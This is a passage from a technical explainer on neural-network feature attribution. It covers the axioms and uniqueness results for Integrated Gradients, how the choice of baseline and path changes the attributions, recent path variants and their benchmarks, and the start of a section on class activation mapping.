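| $x_1$ first, then $x_2$ | 0 | 4 |
| $x_2$ first, then $x_1$ | 4 | 0 |
| Average of these two (Shapley) | 2 | 2 |
| Straight line | 4/3 | 8/3 |

If $x_1$ moves first, the score stays at zero because $x_2$ is still zero, and the whole rise of 4 comes when $x_2$ moves. Along a curved path where $x_1$ grows as $t^a$ and $x_2$ as $2t^b$, with $a$ and $b$ positive, the attribution of $x_1$ is $4a/(a + 2b)$, so choosing $a$ and $b$ can divide the 4 into any two positive parts.

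Economists had already studied this problem as a question of how to divide a shared cost. Suppose several towns share a water system, and $F$ gives its cost for any combination of demands. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley's *Values of Non-Atomic Games* (1974) leads to one way of dividing that cost. Each town pays its demand multiplied by its average marginal cost as all demands grow in fixed proportion from zero to their actual levels. This is the formula for Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero.

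The other well-known method, from Shapley and Martin Shubik, adds the towns one at a time, charges each town the cost it adds when it joins, and averages these charges over all possible orders. The popular attribution method SHAP is based on this. For $n$ features there are $n!$ orders, and each is a path that changes one feature at a time.

Eric Friedman's *Paths and Consistency in Additive Cost Sharing* (2004) proves, in Lundstrom and colleagues' restatement, that a cost-sharing method satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy exactly when it is an average over monotone paths. The average may cover a single path, as in Aumann and Shapley's method, or many, as in Shapley and Shubik's.

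### The claims of 2017 and where they fail

Citing Friedman, Sundararajan and colleagues stated that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. They noted, however, that if averaging is allowed, the average over all orders also satisfies every axiom.

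Lundstrom and colleagues showed that Friedman's theorem does not carry over to neural networks, because it concerns a narrower kind of function:

| | Friedman's cost sharing | Attribution for networks |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Always zero | Any input |
| Value at the baseline | Zero | Any number |
| Smoothness | Slopes change continuously | ReLUs have kinks |
| Direction | Cost never falls when a demand grows | The score can rise or fall |
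| Attributions | Never negative | Positive or negative |

The problems are in the last two rows. Lundstrom and colleagues give a counterexample with $F = x_1 x_2$, a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 0)$. The path makes a detour, going up to $(0, 1)$, across to $(1, 1)$ and down to $(1, 0)$. Moving across adds 1 to the attribution for $x_1$, and moving down subtracts 1 from the attribution for $x_2$. The attributions are 1 and −1, although $F$ is zero at both ends and $x_2$ has the same value in the input as in the baseline. The detour satisfies all four axioms, but no average of monotone paths can reproduce its attributions, because every monotone path gives zero to both features here.

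The claim might hold if paths with detours also counted as path methods, but the axioms would then permit arbitrarily large attributions. For the same function and the input $(1, 1)$, Lundstrom and colleagues let the path run $n$ times clockwise around the unit square before it follows the straight line. Each lap adds 1 to the attribution of $x_1$ and subtracts 1 from that of $x_2$, giving $0.5 + n$ and $0.5 - n$. Even this looser claim is unproven, and they leave open whether every method that satisfies the four axioms is an average over paths of some kind.

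Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no attribution be negative if the score never falls when any feature moves from its baseline value towards its input value. This seems reasonable, and it excludes the detour. With this axiom, Friedman's result holds for smooth functions with any baseline. The proof adds a linear function steep enough to make the score non-decreasing, applies Friedman's theorem to the sum, then uses linearity to subtract the added function. Lundstrom and colleagues extend the result to networks with ReLUs and maxima, provided that almost none of the paths run along kinks.

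The second claim fails for a different reason. Lerma and Lucas noticed that symmetry preservation places a demand on a method only when two features have equal baseline values and equal input values. In such cases a strictly monotone path must keep the two features equal all the way. In all other cases the axiom is silent and the path can bend. They constructed a curve that becomes straight only where the axiom applies. For some inputs this curve doubles back, despite their remark that it is monotone, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give one that never does:

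$$\gamma_i(t) = x_i' + (x_i - x_i')\, t^{(x_i - x_i')^2}$$

The method preserves symmetry because features that move the same distance have the same exponent and so move together. For $x_1 x_2^2$ at $(1, 2)$, the exponents are 1 and 4, and the attributions are 4/9 and 32/9, compared with 4/3 and 8/3 on the straight line.

Lerma and Lucas call their own curve artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line without a specific justification. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) offer such justifications. Both adapt the path to the network and include proofs that their paths preserve symmetry. However, a path that depends on the network may violate linearity, because $F$, $G$ and $F + G$ may each have a different path.

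### Repaired uniqueness results

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove four results that do single out Integrated Gradients:

| Methods considered | Axioms that leave only Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|
| Methods that use a single monotone path | Symmetry preservation and affine scale invariance |
| All methods that use a baseline | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality |
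| All methods that use a baseline | Linearity, completeness, dummy and symmetric monotonicity, plus non-decreasing positivity for networks with ReLUs |
| All methods that use a baseline, on analytic functions | Linearity, a rule for products of powers, and continuity |

The first is the closest to the original claim. Affine scale invariance means that changing units does not affect the attributions. If someone rewrites a model to take temperatures in Celsius instead of Fahrenheit, and converts the input and the baseline as well, temperature should receive the same credit. The curve above breaks this axiom because its exponents depend on the units.

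Together with symmetry, the axiom forces the path to be straight. One can choose units in which every feature that changes runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. These features then have equal values at both ends, so symmetry preservation makes them move together, in a straight line. The path stays straight when converted back to the original units. This result applies only to single paths, so it excludes the Shapley average by assumption.

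The fourth result is the easiest to connect with actual numbers. It applies to analytic functions, which are those that equal their own Taylor series near every point. Let $d_i = x_i - x_i'$ be the distance that feature $i$ moves. The result requires three things of a method:

1. It is linear.
2. For a product of powers $d_1^{m_1} d_2^{m_2} \cdots d_n^{m_n}$, feature $i$ receives the fraction $m_i / (m_1 + \cdots + m_n)$ of the value.
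3. For any analytic function, the attributions for its Taylor polynomials around the baseline approach the attributions for the function itself as the degree grows.

Integrated Gradients is the only method that meets all three conditions. To check the second, let $M$ be the sum of the exponents. At time $t$ on the straight line, every distance is $t$ times its final value. The slope for feature $i$, multiplied by $d_i$, is therefore $m_i\, t^{M-1}$ times the final value of the product. The integral of $t^{M-1}$ from 0 to 1 is $1/M$, so feature $i$ receives the fraction $m_i/M$ of that value. The method is unique because the second condition fixes the attributions for every product of powers, linearity extends them to every polynomial, and the third condition extends them to every analytic function.

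For $x_1 x_2^2$ at the input $(1, 2)$ with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients divides the output of 4 in proportion to the exponents, 1 and 2, so $x_1$ gets 4/3 and $x_2$ gets 8/3. If the function is $x_1 + x_1 x_2^2$, the added $x_1$ term raises the attribution of $x_1$ by 1, to 7/3, and leaves that of $x_2$ at 8/3.

ReLU networks are not analytic, so Lundstrom and Razaviyayn replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation called softplus and make the approximation steadily sharper. They show that the attributions for the smoothed networks converge to those for the original, as long as the straight line does not run along a kink.

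### The straight line or the Shapley average?

These results establish uniqueness only for readers who accept the added axioms. One of them, proportionality, requires each attribution to be proportional to the feature's value when the score depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that this axiom looks more natural for dividing costs than for explaining models. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(1, 2)$, the score is 27, which Integrated Gradients divides into 9 and 18, while the Shapley average gives 10 and 17. The split into 9 and 18 is clearly fairer if the features are money from two investors in one fund, but it is hard to say what fairness would mean if they are the brightness of two pixels.

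The rule for products of powers raises a similar doubt. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider $d_1^{100} d_2$, where Integrated Gradients gives the first feature 100/101 of the credit and Shapley gives each feature half. They regard the equal division as naive given the function's form. But returning either feature to its baseline makes the score zero, so the equal division suits someone who wants to know which features are necessary for a nonzero score.

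Sundararajan and colleagues compare Integrated Gradients with Shapley values on $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of zero and an input of $(1, 3)$. Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the input. Along that line $x_1$ is always the smaller value, so it gets all the credit, which is 1. Shapley changes the features one at a time and credits whichever changes second, so each gets one half when averaged over the two orders. They call preferring one result to the other "somewhat subjective", which seems correct. With one left shoe and three right shoes, only another left shoe would make another pair, which supports giving the left shoe all the credit. But a pair also needs a right shoe, which supports splitting the credit.

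The practical objections to Shapley values are stronger for images. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so switching them from the baseline to the photograph one at a time, in even a single random order, takes 10,000 runs of the network, far more than Integrated Gradients needs. The intermediate pictures are also part photograph and part baseline, which may be unlike anything in training. The faded photographs on Integrated Gradients' straight line may be unusual too, so this difference is one of degree.

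### What the axioms leave open

The axioms do not determine the baseline, which the next section discusses. They also do not guarantee that similar inputs get similar attributions. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ at $(1, 1.01)$ and all of it to $x_2$ at the nearly identical input $(1.01, 1)$. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that such jumps can occur in networks with ReLUs or maxima, and cannot occur when the gradient changes at a limited rate. The Shapley average gives each feature about half the credit at both inputs, so it is more stable in this example.

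A more serious problem is that the axioms do not refer to any question a user might have. Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether someone who sees only the attributions can answer such questions. For example, if a bank's model has scored a loan application, would the score go up or down if the applicant's income were slightly higher?

Their theorem covers methods that are complete and also linear in a particular sense. If a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature must receive what its own function would receive alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP both qualify. The theorem needs two assumptions:

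- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of values in question. A black image normally does, since the range is a small interval around the input.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

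Let $p_0$ be the lowest probability of a correct answer among models with one kind of local behaviour, such as a rising score, and $p_1$ the lowest among models with the other. Then for every rule that uses only the attributions,

$$p_0 + p_1 \leq 1$$

A coin toss already achieves a sum of 1, so in the worst case the attributions are of no help.

A model with one feature shows how this happens. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1. One model computes $x$. Another rises from 0 to 1.1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.9, then falls as $2 - x$. Both score 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness forces an attribution of 1 for both. But a small increase in the feature at the input raises the first score and lowers the second. Completeness fixes the attribution by comparing the input with a distant baseline, whatever the model does between them. The plain gradient at the input is 1 for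 the first model and −1 for the second, which correctly reflects how each score responds. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always detect whether a score responds to a feature if the changes are small enough.

A positive attribution therefore does not imply that increasing the feature would raise the score, and a zero attribution does not imply that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a 2021 *Nature* analysis of cancer trials that made the second inference, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio for patient survival.

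### How much the theorem matters in practice

The theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues first take a very simple family of models, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, and compare the sign of the attribution with the sign of the slope. At an input of 1, with baselines not too far from it, the signs disagree between 25% and 50% of the time.

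They also experimented on five tabular datasets and three datasets of small images. For each dataset they trained ten networks, took 20 examples and varied single features by up to 10% of their range. They asked whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually responsive to the feature. Answers based on Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost all cases. On the tabular data, gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better.

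On the images, every method performed close to chance, including the plain gradient. These results are weaker evidence against attribution maps as people normally use them, because the features were individual pixels, which each have little effect on a classifier, while someone reading a heatmap looks at whole regions. The networks were also small, and the experiments approximated the integral with only 20 steps.

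The theorem also does not apply to some questions. Completeness is exactly the right property for dividing the difference between two scores among the features, as in the molecule example in the previous section. For questions about small changes, Bilodeau and colleagues' advice to fix a concrete task first leads to a direct check: making the changes and running the model.

They calculate how many runs this takes for a model whose output changes no faster than its input. Suppose we want to know whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%. For one feature, their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting such an effect after five random trials, with no false alarms. For ten features together, such as ten pixels under a watermark, they estimate that it takes roughly 20,000 runs to get a chance above 90%. In the worst case, the number of runs grows exponentially with the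 number of features, so this exhaustive check is practical for a few chosen features but not for every pixel of a photograph.

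## How do the baseline and the path change the result?

The axioms leave the baseline to the user, and the attributions depend heavily on it. The function $x_1 x_2^2$ from the earlier sections scores 4 at the input $(1, 2)$. Each of these baselines scores 0, as Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, and each gives attributions that add up to 4:

| Baseline | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
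|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4/3 | 8/3 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 4 |
| (0, 2) | 4 | 0 |

From $(1, 0)$, the straight line is $(1, 2\alpha)$. The slope for $x_2$ along it is $4\alpha$, which averages 2. Since $x_2$ moves by 2, its attribution is $2 \times 2 = 4$. The slope for $x_1$ is also positive, but $x_1$ does not move, so its attribution is zero. None of the three results is an error. With the baseline $(1, 0)$, the attribution measures what $x_2$ adds when $x_1$ is already 1, while the baseline $(0, 0)$ represents both features as absent. A score of zero therefore does not by itself make a baseline neutral.

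### Features that equal their baseline

The feature $x_1$ gets zero because Integrated Gradients multiplies each average slope by $x_i - x_i'$. Any feature with the same value in the input and the baseline therefore gets zero, however strongly the network responds to it. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets zero. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a network that identifies a blackbird. The bird's black feathers get no credit, even if the network relies on them.

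With a white baseline, white pixels get no credit instead of black ones. One remedy, which Lundstrom and colleagues trace to a TensorFlow tutorial, is to average the maps for a black and a white baseline. Black and white pixels can then both get credit, each from the opposite baseline. Suppose, though, that the score is linear, with weight $w$ on a pixel whose brightness $v$ lies between 0 and 1. The two attributions are $wv$ and $w(v - 1)$, and their average is $w(v - 0.5)$, which is zero for a mid-grey pixel. For a linear score, averaging over several baselines gives the same result as using their mean, so a pixel that matches the mean gets no credit. In a deep network, the average slopes along the paths from the two baselines usually differ, so the cancellation is only partial.

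Preprocessing can also change the baseline's colour. Many image classifiers subtract the average colour of the training data before the first layer. If the user sets the baseline to zero after that step, it represents a uniform image in the average colour, not a black one.

### Black, blurred, noisy and sampled baselines

In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee compared fixed and random baselines, including blurred images and two kinds of noise. These baselines suit different questions:

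| Baseline | Question it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | What raised the score as the picture brightened from black? | Black pixels get zero. |
| Blurred copy of the image | What did the fine detail add to the colours and rough shapes? | Smooth areas, such as a clear sky, hardly change and get almost nothing. |
| Random noise | What distinguishes this image from random pixel values? | The map varies from one draw to the next, and noise may have a high score for some class. |
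| Images from the training data | Why does this image score higher than a typical one? | The answer depends on which images count as typical. |

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2021) proposed the last option under the name Expected Gradients, in *Improving Performance of Deep Learning Models with Axiomatic Attribution Priors and Expected Gradients*. They object that black and white images are unlike anything in the training data. Expected Gradients averages the attributions over baselines from a distribution $D$:

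$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x')\big]$$

If $D$ gives equal probability to the three baselines in the first table, the average attributions are 16/9 for $x_1$ and 20/9 for $x_2$, which still add up to 4. In general, the attributions add up to $F(x)$ minus the average score of the baselines. For a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes, the average probability of one class over the training data should be about 0.001, so the attributions for a confident prediction add up to nearly the full predicted probability.

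Lundstrom and colleagues checked which axioms still hold when attributions are averaged over a distribution of baselines. Linearity, dummy, implementation invariance and affine scale invariance all do. Symmetry preservation holds only if swapping the two features also leaves the distribution of baselines unchanged. Two pixels in photographs will rarely meet this condition exactly, because the top of a picture is more often sky than the bottom.

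Training images only partly solve the problem of unnatural inputs, because halfway along the line from one photograph to another, the network receives a blend of the two. The map also depends on the dataset. If the baselines are all cats and dogs, the map for "cat" shows what separates this picture from other cats and dogs, and features common to both animals, such as fur, may get little credit. Computing a full map for each of 100 baselines, with 50 points per line, takes 5,000 gradients. Drawing a new baseline and a new position on the line for each gradient takes less computation but adds random error.

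There is little evidence that one baseline is best for every network. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, tested twelve baselines with their own variant of the method, described below. They measured how well the brightest parts of each map overlapped with the object, on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing the default baseline of zeros with Gaussian noise reduced the overlap from 0.132 to 0.032 for the transformer EVA-02, but only from 0.162 to 0.158 for the convolutional network ResNet101. Five baselines of a single colour gave similar results on both networks. That similarity may not extend to ordinary Integrated Gradients, because the variant drops the factor $x_i - x_i'$.

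Text and transformer patches raise further questions about what "absent" means, which a later section covers.

### Noise and saturation along the path

Even with a sensible baseline, Integrated Gradients maps often have isolated bright pixels scattered over the background. Lundstrom and colleagues report that researchers usually blame sharp fluctuations in the gradient for this.

The path integral adds these fluctuations to the attribution map even where the score is flat. Over a short stretch of the path, the score changes by the sum of each feature's slope times its movement, and large terms in this sum can cancel. Suppose two pixels each brighten by 0.1 between baseline and input, and their slopes are 5 and −5 over one fifth of the path. This stretch adds $5 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.1$ to one attribution and −0.1 to the other, but the score doesn't change. The attributions still sum to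 the change in score, so checking completeness doesn't expose the problem. Adding steps doesn't remove these contributions, because they are part of the exact integral.

Myana and colleagues tracked the score along the straight line for 100 ImageNet photographs, using 200 steps. On average, the score was flat at first, then changed quickly, then levelled off, or saturated. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020), Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that gradients from the saturated part of the path contribute disproportionately to the attributions. They proposed a variant that relies mainly on gradients from the unsaturated part.

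Whether these contributions are noise is partly a matter of judgement. The effects are real, because changing either pixel alone would have changed the score, but they cancel. A reader who wants to know which parts of the photograph produced the rise in score therefore has good reason to discount them.

The proposed fixes either change the path from baseline to input or weight the points along it differently. Either change preserves linearity if it depends only on the input and the baseline, but can break linearity if it depends on the network, as the previous section noted for paths.

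### Other routes from baseline to input

Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, start from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpen it. If $B_s(x)$ is the image after a Gaussian blur of width $s$, the path is

$$\gamma(t) = B_{(1-t)\,s_{\max}}(x)$$

and the attributions follow from the general path formula in the previous section. This method, known as Blur IG, depends only on the image, so it keeps linearity. The attributions add up to the score of the photograph minus the score of its blurred copy. A pixel's brightness can rise and then fall again as the picture sharpens, so a black pixel may get credit, but the path is no longer monotone. Two pixels with equal values at both ends may also differ in between because their neighbours differ, which breaks symmetry preservation.

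*Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) keeps the usual baseline but, at each step, moves only the features with the smallest gradients. Because the path depends on the network's gradients, the method doesn't satisfy linearity.

The function $F = x_1 x_2^2$ shows this in an idealised version of the method in which only the feature with the smaller slope moves. If we add $10x_1$ to $F$, the slope for $x_1$ is larger, so $x_2$ moves first and the attributions at $(1, 2)$ are 14 and 0. If we add $10x_2$ instead, $x_1$ moves first and the attributions are 0 and 24. If the method satisfied linearity, subtracting the added term's attributions would give the same attributions for $F$ in both cases, but it gives 4 and 0 in the first case and 0 and 4 in the second.

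Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, return to a path that does not depend on the network. They take the difference between photograph and baseline in one colour channel, which is a matrix of numbers, and apply a singular value decomposition. This writes the matrix as a sum of simple patterns $\sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$, each of which combines one vertical profile $u_k$ with one horizontal profile $v_k$. The singular value $\sigma_k$ measures the size of the pattern. In natural photographs the large patterns mostly hold the overall layout and the small ones hold texture and noise. The path introduces the large ones first:

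$$\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \sum_k \phi_k(\alpha)\, \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$$

The factor $\phi_k$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 as $\alpha$ goes from $s_k$ to $s_k + \omega$, with

$$s_k = (1 - \omega)\left(1 - \frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_1}\right)$$

Kim and colleagues set $\omega$ to 0.4, so the largest pattern enters between 0 and 0.4, a pattern half as large enters between 0.3 and 0.7, and the smallest patterns enter between 0.6 and 1. With $\omega = 1$, all patterns enter together and the path is the ordinary straight line.

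Linearity, dummy, completeness and implementation invariance all survive. Kim and colleagues also state that their method keeps the full axiomatic guarantees of Integrated Gradients, but their symmetry proof covers a different property. It shows that if rotating the picture by a multiple of 90 degrees, or reflecting it, never changes the score, the attribution map rotates or reflects with the picture. Symmetry preservation, by contrast, concerns pairs of features, and a picture of four pixels is enough to break it. Let the baseline be black and the input be

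$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

With $\omega = 0.4$, the top left pixel is at 1.16 and the top right pixel at 0.74 when the largest pattern is complete. Adding the rest of the smaller pattern then brings both to 1. If the score is the product of these two pixels, swapping them doesn't change it, and they have equal values at both ends of the path, but their attributions are about 0.28 and 0.72. The bottom right pixel rises to about 0.41 and returns to 0, so a black pixel can get credit here too.

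A theorem supports ordering the patterns by size. For any given number of patterns, keeping the largest ones approximates the full difference with the smallest possible squared error. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this does not make the attributions faithful to the network, and they treat faithfulness as something to test experimentally.

Their main measure subtracts a deletion score from an insertion score. Insertion restores pixels in order of attributed importance, deletion removes them in that order, and both record how the network's confidence changes. On ImageNet, the new path beat all nine methods they compared it with:

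| Network | Integrated Gradients | Guided IG | Blur IG | Spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.159 | 0.251 | 0.312 | 0.342 |
| VGG16 | 0.240 | 0.281 | 0.326 | 0.374 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.192 | 0.303 | 0.347 | 0.378 |

In tests on three datasets with three networks each, the new path came first in seven of the nine combinations. With ResNet18, it lost to Blur IG on pictures of pets, and to Blur IG and another method on pictures of flowers. When the network was retrained without the half of the pixels that the new path ranked highest, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 30%, lower than for any other method. The new path takes about 16% longer to compute than the straight line. In a small trial on text, it worked about as well as Integrated Gradients only when $\omega$ was large, which suggests that the ordering by size helps mainly with pictures.

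### Other weights on the same route

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) keeps the straight line but starts from random points on it, which makes the method a special case of Expected Gradients. For a photograph and a black baseline, the starting points are darker versions of the photograph, so the method is suited to explaining why the photograph scores higher than those versions.

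No random sampling is actually necessary. A gradient at position $\alpha$ counts only when the starting point lies before $\alpha$, so its expected weight is the probability $G(\alpha)$ of drawing such a starting point:

$$\mathrm{PSIG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 G(\alpha)\, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

If the starting points are spread evenly along the line, $G(\alpha) = \alpha$, so each gradient is weighted in proportion to how far along the path it lies. The method then takes no more computation than Integrated Gradients.

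Kamalov and colleagues prove that these weights reduce the variance of an attribution to one third if noise in the gradient is random and independent at every point of the path. They tested this on three functions of three variables, adding artificial noise to the gradients in 1,000 trials, and measured variance ratios between 0.334 and 0.339. The experiment confirms the calculation but does not show that gradient noise in real networks is independent in this way.

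A smaller variance is also an advantage only if the attribution itself does not shrink as much. Multiplying every ordinary attribution by 0.577 would also reduce the variance to a third, without making the map any clearer. Under the same noise assumption, one can compare the noise with the size of the attribution:

| Slope along the path | Integrated Gradients | Path-sampled | Noise relative to the attribution |
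|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, as for the score $x_1$ at 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 15% higher |
| Growing, as for $x_1$ in $x_1 x_2^2$ at (1, 2) | 4/3 | 1 | 23% lower |
| 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, as for $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 2.3 times as high |

The last row is the worrying one because it resembles the fireboat photograph in the TensorFlow tutorial, where most of the rise comes early and the rest of the path is saturated. Path sampling gives the saturated stretch the most weight, while Miglani and colleagues recommend giving it the least.

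The method keeps linearity, dummy, symmetry preservation and implementation invariance. It loses ordinary completeness because the attributions add up to $F(x)$ minus the average score along the path. Sensitivity (a) can fail as a result. For example, the function $4x - 3x^2$ rises from 0 to 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, but its average over that range is also 1, so its only feature gets an attribution of zero.

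IDGI changes the weights in another way. Yang, Wang and Bilgic introduced it in *IDGI* (2023), whose full name is Important Direction Gradient Integration. To first order, a small step changes the score only through the part of the step that points along the gradient. IDGI replaces each step on the path with a step along the gradient that produces the same change in score, $dF$. With $g$ for the gradient, the attribution is

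$$\mathrm{IDGI}_i(x) = \int \frac{g_i^2}{\sum_j g_j^2}\, dF$$

Each stretch of the path now adds to the map only the amount by which the score changes along it. In the example with slopes of 5 and −5, a stretch where the score doesn't change adds nothing to either pixel.

Myana and colleagues keep this structure but replace the squared gradients with a softmax:

$$\mathrm{ERIG}_i(x) = \int \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}\, dF$$

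The formula comes from finding the most even weights that still favour features with large squared slopes. The temperature $\tau$ controls how even the weights are, and a value of 3 worked well across several networks. At very high temperatures, every feature gets the same share, so the map is extremely stable but doesn't show where the evidence lies.

Both formulas give weights that sum to one, so completeness holds. It holds exactly for any number of steps, because the software multiplies the weights by differences between successive scores, and these differences always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. Comparing the sum of the attributions with the change in score therefore can't show whether the user took too few steps.

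IDGI and the entropy-regularized version both violate linearity and fail to distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. For the score $x_1 - x_2$ at $(3, 1)$ with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients attributes 3 to $x_1$ and −1 to $x_2$. The squared slopes are equal, so both other methods split the total of 2 into 1 and 1, which gives $x_2$ a positive attribution even though it lowers the score. Applied to $x_1$ and $-x_2$ as separate functions, IDGI gives $(3, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$, which add up to the correct $(3, -1)$ instead of $(1, 1)$.

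The two newer methods also omit the factor $x_i - x_i'$. For the same score and input with a baseline of $(0, 1)$, only $x_1$ changes. Integrated Gradients attributes the entire rise of 3 to $x_1$, while the two newer methods attribute 1.5 to each feature. Without the factor, a blackbird's feathers can receive attribution with a black baseline, but the attributions no longer measure the effect of moving each feature from its baseline value to its input value.

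The softmax also gives a positive weight to a feature with zero slope, because $e^0 = 1$, a problem IDGI does not have. For the score $x_1$ at $x_1 = 1$, in a network that ignores its second input, a temperature of 3 gives $x_1$ an attribution of 0.58 and the unused feature 0.42, which violates the dummy axiom. The map also depends on the scale of the score. Doubling the score multiplies the squared slopes by four, which has the same effect on the weights as dividing the temperature by four. A temperature chosen for logits may therefore be unsuitable for probabilities.

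The table lists what each method keeps, apart from implementation invariance, which all of them satisfy:

| Method | Attributions add up to | Linearity | Dummy | Symmetry preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur IG | $F(x)$ minus the score of the blurred image | Yes | Yes | No |
| Guided IG | $F(x) - F(x')$ | No | Yes | Yes |
| Spectral | $F(x) - F(x')$ | Yes | Yes | Only for rotations and reflections of the whole image |
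| Path-sampled | $F(x)$ minus the average score on the path | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IDGI | $F(x) - F(x')$ | No | Yes | Yes |
| Entropy-regularized | $F(x) - F(x')$ | No | No | Yes |

### Gains and who measured them

Myana and colleagues compared their method with five others on ImageNet, using six networks. On insertion, deletion and a related measure, their method led the best competitor by only 0.44% on average, and IDGI often scored slightly higher. The gains were larger in stability and in overlap with the object. Overlap was about 28% better than the next-best method's, averaged over three measures.

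The new method's advantage in stability depends on the measure. One measure applies 50 small random disturbances to each image and records the largest resulting distance from the original map. For ResNet101, this distance was 0.69 for Integrated Gradients and 0.000086 for the new method, about 8,000 times smaller. But the measure uses absolute distances, so dividing every attribution by 1,000 would improve the result a thousandfold. On a measure that corrects for the size of the attributions, the advantage shrinks to a factor of 28. With a vision transformer on pictures of pets, the new method had the worst corrected result of the six methods.

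In another experiment, they multiplied each weight by the sign of the slope, so that a feature whose slope keeps changing sign along the path gets little credit. Whether this improved the maps depended on the test. For ResNet101, the overlap with the object rose from 0.162 to 0.251, but the insertion score, which measures how well a map ranks the pixels that restore the network's confidence, fell from 0.489 to 0.311.

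The reported gains for the three 2026 proposals come from benchmarks run by the teams that proposed them, and path sampling has been tested only on three small functions. The evidence for IDGI is somewhat stronger, because Myana and colleagues tested it as a competitor to their own method. On all six networks, IDGI beat Integrated Gradients on insertion and deletion, but its maps overlapped less with the object. Kim and colleagues did not include IDGI in their main comparison, and neither they nor Myana's team tested the other's method.

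Where the two teams tested the same methods, their results sometimes conflict. In Kim and colleagues' ImageNet results, Guided IG has a better deletion score than Integrated Gradients on all three networks, but in Myana and colleagues' results it has a worse score on all six. The teams used different networks and different procedures for removing pixels, and either could explain the reversal. Guided IG is also much slower, because each step depends on the one before, so the software can't process the steps in a batch. Myana and colleagues measured 31.7 milliseconds per step, compared with 1.6 for Integrated Gradients and 9.4 for Blur IG.

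## How does Grad-CAM work in a convolutional network?

Unlike Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM requires no baseline or path, and its maps show smooth patches on a coarse grid. It extends class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou and colleagues built for networks with a particular arrangement of final layers. Grad-CAM has firm guarantees only for those networks.

### Class activation mapping

In a network that ends with global average pooling and one linear layer, the logit is a weighted sum of the feature maps' means. Each mean is a sum over the $Z$ positions of the grid, divided by $Z$. Changing the order of the two sums gives

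$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c\, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k = \sum_{i,j} \left[ \frac{1}{Z} \sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k \right]$$

if we ignore the linear layer's constant term, or bias. The bracket is the contribution of position $(i, j)$ to the logit. CAM displays this quantity without the factor $1/Z$, which only changes the scale.

For example, take two feature maps on a grid of four cells, with weights 3 and −1:

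$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both means are 1, so the logit is $3 - 1 = 2$. The top left cell contributes 3 and each bottom cell −0.5, which adds up to 2.

Many networks of the time ended in fully connected layers. To use CAM on them, Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with a convolutional layer with 1,024 feature maps, global average pooling and a linear layer, then trained the modified networks further on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. In most cases this lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points.

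Zhou and colleagues tested the maps by drawing a box around the largest connected region above 20% of the map's peak. With five guesses per image, their version of GoogLeNet failed to name and box the object correctly in 43.0% of cases, compared with 50.6% for boxes drawn from plain gradients. They trained the network without any boxes. A version that used the maximum of each feature map instead of its average did slightly worse, at 45.3%. They explain that averaging encourages the network to find all the distinctive parts of an object rather than just one, as taking the maximum does.

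### From CAM to Grad-CAM

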